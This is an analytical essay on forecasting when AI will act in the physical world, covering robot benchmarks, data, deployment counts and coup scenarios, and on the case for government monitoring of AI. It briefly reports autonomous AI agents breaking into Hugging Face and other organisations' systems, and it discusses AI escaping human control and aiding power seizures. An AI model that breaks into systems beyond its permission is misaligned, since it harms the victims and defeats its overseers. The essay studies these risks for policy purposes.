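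*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their livelihoods can vote, strike or stop the construction of data centres, and a society in turmoil may not be able to pay for the next generation of chips. People can also have influence without working, as pensioners do in many democracies. However, strikes work only while somebody needs the strikers' labour, so if resistance is the main safeguard, it has to come fairly early.

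### Armed and policing machines

A small group could also use obedient machines to seize power. A coup requires soldiers and police, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that take orders from one office would remove that safeguard. Better alignment, in the sense of making AI do what its operators want, wouldn't help and might make the coup easier.

Binder makes a similar argument about governments already in power. They have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and this has made them more accountable. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found a great deal of oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a windfall if they are in place first.

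Automation could also shift power between countries. If industrial output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start can produce four times as many weapons and other goods as its rival. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race, even if another country developed the most advanced AI.

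These machines would still need maintenance, so their technicians could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can. But there would probably be far fewer technicians than soldiers, so they would be easier to select for loyalty. A government that bought its machines abroad would also depend on the manufacturer for software and spare parts. This might restrain the government, but it would give the manufacturer a dangerous amount of power.

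The ban on killing machines that Russell described to the Senate might not cover unarmed robots that follow protesters home or block the streets around a parliament. Such robots could also help a government stay in power against the will of its people.

### What a regulator would watch

If Karnofsky is right, a regulator who counts robots will miss the main danger. To monitor it, the regulator would need to know what the most capable models can do, how well their developers secure them, which bank accounts and computer systems the models can control, and which workers they can direct.

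If the dependence argument is right, the automation of energy, chipmaking and repair is the most important thing to monitor. A few thousand robots that could maintain a power grid would do far more to make AI self-sufficient than a million that serve coffee. Cotra and Lee agreed that it is useful to track robots' capabilities and numbers, but Lee would pay particular attention to humanoids. If companies keep buying specialised machines instead, he would take that as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a task in the supply chain, and wants someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it needs.

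Cotra thinks AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades. If Cotra is right, counting humanoid robots and tracking staffing at chip factories would give regulators little warning, so they would also have to monitor laboratories.

The regulator should ask how many people have to agree before armed or policing machines act. A thousand machines under fifty commanders who can each refuse an order are less useful for a coup than a hundred that obey one person. A civilian regulator may have trouble finding this out, because armies and police forces tend to keep such arrangements secret.

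The number of people that AI depends on should be easier to estimate. Power companies and chipmakers have to plan for strikes and epidemics, so many probably know the smallest staff that could keep a site running for a week or a month. A regulator could ask for that figure every year. If it fell, people would be losing the ability to stop AI by refusing to work for it. A high figure would be less informative, because AI systems could take control while still needing millions of workers.

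## Why the timing is hard to forecast

Two of the 2023 Senate witnesses gave dates for their warnings, and some of those dates can now be checked. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing steps in a biological attack within two to three years, or by mid-2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he urged Congress at the end of the hearing to aim for 2025 or 2026, and perhaps even 2024, for rules to restrain such systems. He expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, but maybe not much longer.

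Amodei got his dates by extrapolating three trends. The number of chips that developers used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five a year, the chips' speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these give

slowest: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

fastest: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

After three years, the slow version yields about 180 times as much training power, and the fast version yields 8,000 times as much. Even if a forecaster knew which version was right, the calculation doesn't show how much training power a model needs before it can help someone make a weapon, and none of the three trends concerns robots.

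Amodei's date for biology held up fairly well as a forecast of what AI could do. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the model could help them, and there is no public record of a large-scale biological attack that relied on AI. The lack of an attack doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which described what might happen without safeguards, but it does make the forecast hard to assess. The safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have been as great as he thought.

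The forecast that AI systems would become autonomous has come true mainly on computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were autonomous by most definitions. A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 could program a robot dog in minutes but couldn't get it to fetch a ball.

Bengio estimated that AI would match people on most cognitive tasks in a few years to a couple of decades. He had previously expected this to take between a few decades and a century. The new range extends to about 2043, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He also believed that AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning and that researchers might be close to a breakthrough. That belief gained support in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers.

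Predicted timelines also tend to get shorter when people repeat them. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal said the witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and cited their warnings about biology. But Amodei's forecast of two to three years was about people misusing AI, which doesn't require the AI to be superhuman. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio answered that there was a lot of uncertainty because "research is impossible to predict".

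Neither witness gave a date for capable robots. When AI will act on a large scale in the physical world depends on how well it does computer-based work, how well it controls machines, and how many machines there are. These three trends move at different speeds.

### Work on computers

The best-known measure of the first trend is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI is expected to complete half the time. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR had skilled professionals and AI agents attempt the same set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025.

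An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail many two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

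Progress on computers is the best-measured of the three trends, but the measurements have become least useful for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters can still extend the trend line past 16 hours, but they have no reliable measurements to check it against.

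### Control of machines

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI time horizons in software with those in other kinds of work. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. When models operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took around 20 months to double.

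The Tesla figure comes from records that drivers submitted to a tracking website. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look more capable than it is. On the other hand, METR thought Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. Driving was also the only physical skill for which METR reported a trend, so we can infer little from the comparison about robots that handle objects.

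The speed of doubling matters a great deal because physical work usually demands high reliability. Suppose that a car needs human help on average once every *k* hours, at random. Its chance of completing a trip of *t* hours alone is

P = e^(−t/k)

If failures occur at a constant rate, a self-driving car has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour trip without one when the average time between failures, *k*, is 1.44 hours, and a 99% chance when *k* is 99.5 hours. Going from 50% to 99% therefore requires *k* to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings. That would take two years if *k* doubled every four months, and ten years if it doubled every 20 months. Even at 99%, the car would fail on one trip in a hundred, which is too many for a car with nobody at the wheel.

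Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works on models that control robots and found no accepted standard benchmark. Laboratories test their models on their own robots in their own rooms, so their results are rarely comparable. The most widely reported test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and several models now score between 97% and 99% on it.

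High test scores greatly overstate how well robot models cope with small changes in their surroundings. The well-known models OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90% on the ordinary test, but dropped to 0% when other researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, did better but succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In a separate study, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction they received. The models had apparently memorised movements, which is of little use in a kitchen where the cups aren't always in the same place.

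A forecaster who had relied on the LIBERO test would have thought that robot arms were nearly ready for general use. Newer tests may be more informative. *RobotWorld* (2026), for example, examines whether AI agents can complete tasks reliably across different robots and physical demands. But forecasters need several years of results on the same test to identify a trend.

### Why physical skill lags

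In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People call this *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that natural selection has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so we don't notice how difficult these skills are, and that abstract reasoning, which evolved recently, feels difficult because we aren't very good at it.

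A similar problem occurs even without a robot. OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate an ordinary computer, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined, as METR notes. The models had often planned the right steps but missed the button.

Moravec's paradox describes a pattern and doesn't set a limit. It gives no reason to expect physical skill to lag by ten years rather than fifty. To estimate the lag, we need to look at the particular obstacles.

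#### Training data

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but there is no similar store of robot movements. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the difference in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He converted the words and images that train a large vision-language model into time and got roughly 100,000 years, according to the abstract of his talk at NYU.

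Robot data is growing quickly from a very low base. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that used more than 100,000 hours. That is tenfold growth in about two years, but 100,000 hours is only 11.4 years:

100,000 years ÷ 11.4 years ≈ 8,800

If robot data grew tenfold every two years, it would catch up in just under eight years, around 2034. But two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and hours may be the wrong measure, since a robot that folds the same towel for a year adds little useful data. RT-1, an early Google model, gained more from adding variety to its data than from adding quantity. Robot models also build on models already trained on web data, and they can learn from simulations and videos of people, so they may need far less than 100,000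 years of data.

Roboticists disagree about what to do. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are among those who believe more data will make humanoids capable of surgery or factory work within a few years. Goldberg would use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, and let them collect data on the job. He has an interest in this approach through his company, Ambi Robotics, but it could produce data quickly. If 100,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 200 million hours annually and reach 100,000 years of data in less than four and a half years.

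The timing is uncertain partly because robots need data to become useful, and companies won't pay to put 100,000 of them to work, which would generate that data, until they are useful. Progress could be slow for a long time and then speed up sharply, and during the slow period it would be hard to distinguish from failure.

#### Testing and hardware

Experiments with robots also take longer than experiments with software. METR says it could in theory run about 1,000 attempts at its software tasks in a day, although a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in practice. RoboArena, a project that compares robot models, needed seven institutions with the same type of robot to collect a little over 600 comparisons. Somebody usually has to put the objects back after every attempt. Another project, AutoEval, has automated this for a few scenes and can run tests day and night.

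A robot's surroundings also keep changing while it computes what to do. Large models make only a few decisions a second, but a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. Developers therefore have the model plan a short series of movements at once, but if an object slips from the robot's grip partway through, the robot may react late. Humanoids are even harder to control because their legs, waist and arms have to move together while the robot keeps its balance. Kadam and Parsa add that data for humanoids is scarce because having people steer them remotely is expensive. Robots also have hardware problems that better software won't fix, such as worn-out motors.

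#### Is the lag shrinking?

Robots have improved a lot since 2023, when Google introduced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Kadam and Parsa describe models that can clean homes they have never seen. One training method lets a robot learn from its own attempts as well as from human demonstrations and corrections. On the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, this method more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. DreamZero, a model that predicts both its own movements and what its camera will see next, adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data.

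These are mostly developers' reports about their own robots. They are good evidence that physical skill is improving, but the lag shrinks only if physical skill improves faster than software ability, and in the one direct comparison, with Tesla, it improved more slowly. Each halving of the failure rate doubles reliability, and a robot that fails once an hour needs about eleven doublings to work a 2,000-hour year without failing.

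METR is more optimistic about areas where AI is weak in general. It found no clear case of slower-than-exponential progress in the areas it examined, and it thought AI that could do only seconds or minutes of a person's work might do days or weeks of it within five years. But it warned that researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress, and its data mostly left out nursing, one of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States.

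### Numbers deployed

The market research company IDC estimated that manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, MGR Online reports. That was 508% more than the year before, which implies about 3,000 in 2024. China alone made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an official at its industry ministry expected over 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times (2026).

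An increase from 18,000 to 100,000 would be about 5.6-fold, but the two figures measure different things. IDC counted robots that manufacturers worldwide had shipped, while the Chinese ministry counts robots that factories in China have made, including any still in storage. The true growth rate could therefore be noticeably higher or lower.

How long would it take to go from 100,000 robots a year to 10 million? If output grows by a factor of *g* every year, the answer is

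years = log(100) ÷ log(g)

| Growth in output | Years needed | Output reaches 10 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 times a year | 2.7 | Around 2029 |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 | Around 2033 |
| 30% a year | 17.6 | Around 2044 |
| Doubling every six years | 39.9 | Around 2066 |

The last row uses the recent growth rate of the world's stock of robots of all kinds. All four rows start from the same number, and we can't tell from the production figures which is right. The growth rate in the first row seems unlikely to last, because an industry that made 3,000 units two years earlier can grow sixfold by supplying laboratories, trade shows and curious companies, and there is a limited number of those buyers. Governments can also change the rate. For example, from 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad. But the rate depends mostly on whether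 humanoids become useful enough for ordinary businesses to buy them, which in turn depends on their physical skill.

Robotaxis are fewer than humanoid robots but heavier. A December 2025 software recall covered 3,067 Waymo cars. At 50 kilometres per hour, those cars would have nearly 500 times the kinetic energy of all 18,000 humanoids at walking pace.

Even among humanoids, the number of units is a poor guide to danger. A hundred thousand robots that each work 100 hours a year spend as many total hours among people as 5,000 that each work 2,000. At least some humanoids are also presumably meant for company rather than labour, since China's industry ministry has proposed a rule against robots that encourage emotional dependence.

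Robot counts can also understate what AI can do in the physical world. If companies sell ten million clumsy robots and then find software that makes them competent, AI's ability to act in the physical world could grow enormously within days while the count stays the same.

### Past forecasts

Forecasts about self-driving cars have mostly been too early. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, wouldn't need one. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

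Both men had something to sell, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. A car that drives well for an hour can look nearly finished even though most of the doublings in reliability are still to come.

Sceptics have made mistakes too. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. He predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, so he was wrong unless the help its cars get from remote employees means the service isn't driverless.

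Brooks has done better on household robots so far. He expected that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter. Today's models can clean an unfamiliar kitchen, which is impressive but doesn't involve climbing stairs. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicted that deployed robots would still be far less dexterous than human hands in 2036.

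Sceptics can also be proved wrong very quickly. At the Senate hearing, Blumenthal recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The timing remains hard to forecast even when many experts are asked. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference seems to come largely from the wording. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. Such surveys show that researchers take the possibility seriously, but they are a weak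 basis for choosing a year.

### The order of events and leading indicators

The order of events is easier to forecast than the dates, because some steps depend on others:

1. AI acts on the physical world through computers, laboratories and paid workers. This has already begun.
2. AI-controlled machines become common in places that people have mapped or arranged for them, such as warehouses and certain streets, before they become common in homes and on building sites.
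3. Robots work with remote human help before they work without it, since a company can sell the first kind while it collects data for the second.
4. Robots learn to maintain power grids, factories and other robots. An industrial explosion would require this step.

The steps might still not follow this order in every case. Armies may skip the third step because an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator. The second and third steps could also happen almost together if one general model worked nearly everywhere.

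A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes before the harm it warns of. Several would show how far along this sequence robots are:

| Leading indicator | What a change would suggest | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far a robot's success rate falls when someone moves the objects | A small fall means that robots may soon work outside the rooms where they trained | Developers can train for the test |
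| Hours of robot work that companies record each year | Rapid growth means that the data shortage may be ending | Repetitive work adds little |
| Average working time between human interventions | A long interval means that companies may soon remove the supervisors | A company can lengthen it by choosing easier jobs |
| Share of business customers who order more robots after a year | A high share means that the robots are useful and sales may keep growing | Subsidies can hide disappointment |

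The time between interventions is probably the most useful of these, because the reliability formula above uses it directly. If it doubled every 20 months, a regulator would have years to prepare for unsupervised robots, but if it started doubling every four months, the regulator might have only one or two. Companies that supervise their robots remotely can record it easily, but few outsiders see it. METR had to estimate it for Tesla from drivers' own records, and couldn't estimate it for Waymo.

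## The case for monitoring before such systems are widespread

In *monitoring*, a public body regularly collects information, whereas a *restriction* limits what people may build, sell or operate. For example, a government could require companies to report how often their robots need human help without limiting what the robots may do.

People can support monitoring without supporting restriction. Someone who expects robots to stay clumsy for thirty years may oppose restricting them but still want the government to count them, since the figures would show who was right. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill a person can also support a ban on such machines without waiting for several years of data.

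Political proposals tend to mix monitoring with restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the US Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Incident reporting is monitoring, while requiring a model to pass an evaluation before deployment is a restriction. A test can be either, depending on whether a company may still sell a model that fails it.

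Some people resist monitoring because they reasonably expect it to lead to restriction. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware so that governments know when to restrain AI development. But the same reports could also show that a restriction is unnecessary, for example if hospital robots injure fewer people than the equipment they replaced.

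### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument about when to act comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this rarely happens. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

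Control becomes harder partly because people come to depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form and obstruct attempts to control it. In the first year of delivery robots, a town could ban them from narrow pavements and only one company would object. Ten years later, shops may have closed their counters and come to rely on the robots, so their owners would probably fight a ban.

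Machines that run on software are easier to correct once they are in wide use than most of the technologies Collingridge knew. Waymo could update the software in its whole fleet after the San Francisco blackout, and a regulator who learned that robots approach people too fast could order a lower speed for all of them. But a software update can't give a robot stronger brakes or restore the pharmacists a hospital has lost.

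*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not really a dilemma. It is at least less rigid than it sounds, because knowledge of a technology's effects and control over them both come in degrees, and governments can influence both. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. Monitoring can give regulators knowledge of these effects earlier, when there is less to undo.

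Early monitoring works only if the danger shows signs early, and a software fault shared by many machines may not show any. Records of which machines share software would therefore help more than accident counts.

### Information that nobody can collect later

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build their own capacity to monitor AI. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time. Governments already do this with inflation and road traffic. For AI, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products on the market, track research, and assess how mature AI is in areas that matter to policy. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as a national record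 of harm from AI and competitions that track progress in industrial robots.

Whittlestone and Clark used Amazon as an example of what happens when a company does the measuring. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, Amazon ended the contest because progress had been slower than the company hoped. If a government had kept it going, forecasters would now have about twelve years of results on the same kind of task. They lack such a record, and it would have been informative even in years when progress was slow.

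Some information can't be recovered later if nobody records it at the time. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Finding such an increase requires a count of injuries from before the robots arrived. If a warehouse has 40 injuries in its first year with robots, they seem to have made it safer if it had 60 the year before, and more dangerous if it had 20. If nobody kept a record of injuries and hours worked, inspectors can't later determine which happened.

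Regulators also need practice. Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to produce public employees who understand the technology and can advise the rest of government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations listed in an OpenAI policy blueprint have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. A government can't require robots to pass a test that nobody has developed, or compare companies' reports if each company counts human interventions differently.

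Measurement can change how companies behave, even without restrictions. In 2018, the research project Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis software from several companies worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. A year later, the US measurement agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. But IBM is a famous company with a reputation to protect, and a supplier of warehouse software that the public has never heard of may not care about a critical report.

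Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments didn't build this capacity, companies would release harmful products that officials lacked the tools to deal with, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and industry would pay for measurements that suited its own interests. Some of this has happened with robots. China's suspension of driverless permits after the Wuhan outage also applied to companies whose cars had not stalled, and much of the published evidence on robot safety comes from companies that tested their own products. Governments did build part of what the two proposed, though, so these cases don't fully test the prediction.

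### What governments have built since 2021

Most of the oversight governments have built is for AI models. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and the US government evaluates models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed transparency laws. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers can later use the evidence to write precise rules. In September 2026, California added two laws on independent evaluation and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

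Makers of physical machines could easily fall outside such laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text. If the same rule of thumb holds for a robot model with 3 billion parameters and a trillion fragments of data, its training takes

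6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10^22 calculations

The threshold is about 5,600 times higher than this. The bill would not apply to a company that put such a model in a million robots, unless the company also trained a far larger model. Driverless cars are a partial exception to this neglect, because US regulators have required crash reports for them since 2021.

### A three-year standard

Suppose that a safety standard for humanoids takes 36 months to write. If output grows by a factor of *g* every year, it will be *g*³ times as large when the standard is finished:

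doubling every year: 2³ = 8 times

growing 5.6-fold every year: 5.6³ ≈ 176 times

The table starts from 100,000 robots a year, about what a Chinese official expected his country to make in 2026. The last column shows the highest annual output at which work on the standard can begin and still finish before output reaches a million robots a year.

| Growth in output | Yearly output after 36 months | Robots made in the meantime | Latest output at which to start |
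| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% a year | 220,000 | 520,000 | 455,000 a year |
| Doubling every year | 800,000 | 1.4 million | 125,000 a year |
| 5.6 times a year | 17.6 million | 21 million | 5,700 a year |

At 30% growth, the regulator could wait almost six years before starting. If output doubles every year, the regulator has about four months. In the fastest case, it should have started by 2025, when manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoids. Growth that fast probably won't last, since it would bring output to 17.6 million robots a year, about one for every five motor vehicles the world makes. But a regulator who doesn't know the growth rate can't choose the right time to start, and finding out the rate costs very little compared with writing a standard.

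Early monitoring also saves regulators time. A regulator who must first spend a year finding out what is on the market will finish after four years instead of three. If output doubles every year, it will by then be 16 times its starting level, rather than 8 times.

The calculation shows how many machines might need new parts if the standard requires something that software can't provide. It doesn't show that a million robots are dangerous, as they may sit unused most of the time.

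Legislation could also take three years or more. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2026, 41 months after the Senate hearing at which all three witnesses supported a duty to report failures.

### Objections

#### Early rules may fit the wrong technology

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends *permissionless innovation*, the idea that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should mostly respond to harm after it occurs. In his 2014 book of that name, he argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best-case ones from happening. Collingridge's dilemma can also support this view, because if nobody can foresee a technology's effects, nobody can foresee which rules it will need. We also can't assume that governments will get faster. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge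 Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) lists growing government dysfunction among the reasons that law falls behind technology.

A regulator who wrote rules for robots in 2018 would probably have had factory arms in mind, and might have required makers to list every movement in advance. No robot that runs on a vision-language-action model could comply. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has similarly criticized recent AI bills because their definitions may not fit future models. Amodei also thinks that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have risked imposing pointless requirements while missing the most serious dangers.

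The risk that early rules will fit the wrong technology is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but a much weaker reason to delay monitoring, because a useless question on a form does less harm than a useless rule and is easier to remove. Amodei drew roughly this conclusion when he supported starting with transparency laws. But forms can fit the wrong technology too. A regulator who counted only humanoid robots would learn little if companies bought specialised machines instead, and each change to the form makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. It therefore makes sense to begin with a few measurements that apply to almost any machine, such as hours worked near people.

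#### Existing law may be enough

If a robot crushes someone's hand, the victim can sue. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict harm, because courts consider it after it has happened. Fear of a lawsuit may also lead companies to take precautions that no regulator would have thought of.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a fleet has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. This costs society $100 million a year on average. If the company is worth $2 billion, it can lose at most that much, so the risk costs it only $2 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend $50 million removing a danger that costs everyone else far more. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers need accident figures too.

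Victims also have to show who was at fault. Perlo and colleagues ask whom to blame when a highly autonomous robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ. The answer might depend on which version of the software was running, and a court can't establish that unless somebody recorded it. Amodei argues that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, in a November 2026 passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Existing law can therefore be worth keeping and still work better with monitoring.

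#### Reporting may favour large companies

A reporting system that costs $200,000 a year would take 20% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $1 million, but only 0.02% if it is $1 billion. Critics close to the White House say the leading AI companies are lobbying for rules that protect their dominance, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face the same accusation. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

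CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly companies adopt AI. Most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of filing an incident report.

The usual way to keep regulation from driving small companies out of the market is to exempt them, and OpenAI wants national rules to cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models. This works less well for machines, because a small company can sell a heavy robot. A regulator could instead set the threshold by the number of machines and the energy of each. It could also ask mainly for figures that companies already record, such as how often a robot calls for help. A pilot project could test whether small firms would still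 leave the market.

#### Monitoring may become surveillance

A robot has to see a kitchen to clean it. Perlo and colleagues warn that such a robot, unlike a fixed camera, can move around while it collects data, and that someone in a government or company who gained access could use it to follow people day and night. If regulators collect robots' operating records, they might create the surveillance risk they ought to prevent.

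Whittlestone and Clark set two limits in their footnotes. Governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see, and they would test products on existing datasets instead of gathering new ones that might infringe people's privacy. These limits protect people well, but they would keep regulators from seeing some of the most useful figures, such as how many remote employees Waymo has per car, which no customer can see.

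A regulator could monitor companies more closely without intruding further on people's homes by collecting totals. It may need to know, for example, that 4,000 robots worked 8 million hours and requested help 20,000 times, but it can learn that without any images. Investigators would need the recording of a serious accident, and a separate law could set out when they may obtain it. Some people will still object to any official list of homes with robots, however well the system is engineered.

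#### A country that acts alone may fall behind

Helen Toner, a China specialist and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee that foreign competition was a weaker argument against regulation than it seemed (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). The argument is that if only one country burdens its companies, foreign competitors may overtake them, leaving the country with less of the industry and less influence over the technology. Toner thought Chinese AI was far from overtaking American AI, and that China was already imposing regulations of its own.

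Her first point is less reassuring about robots, because China already makes humanoids in large numbers. But a duty to report would normally cover every robot used in a country, wherever it was made, so a Chinese company selling in the United States would have to file the same reports as an American one. A government worried about falling behind also needs to know how far behind it is, which is one reason *The Closing Window* recommends tracking progress in other countries.

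### How positions changed in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as proof that the risks had arrived. He wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others) and a government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

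On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, after some of its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that AI development accelerated by AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". NDTV described the call for mandatory rules as a reversal. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against.

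A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond testing and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had described pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

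President Donald Trump refused to slow AI, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, however, Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors, which shows that a government can still support inspecting a technology it refuses to slow.

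*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the most advanced models more generally. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi supports most of the outline but doubts that it would be easy to enforce. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. The companies that had promised evaluators the same access as employees were also not fully providing it.

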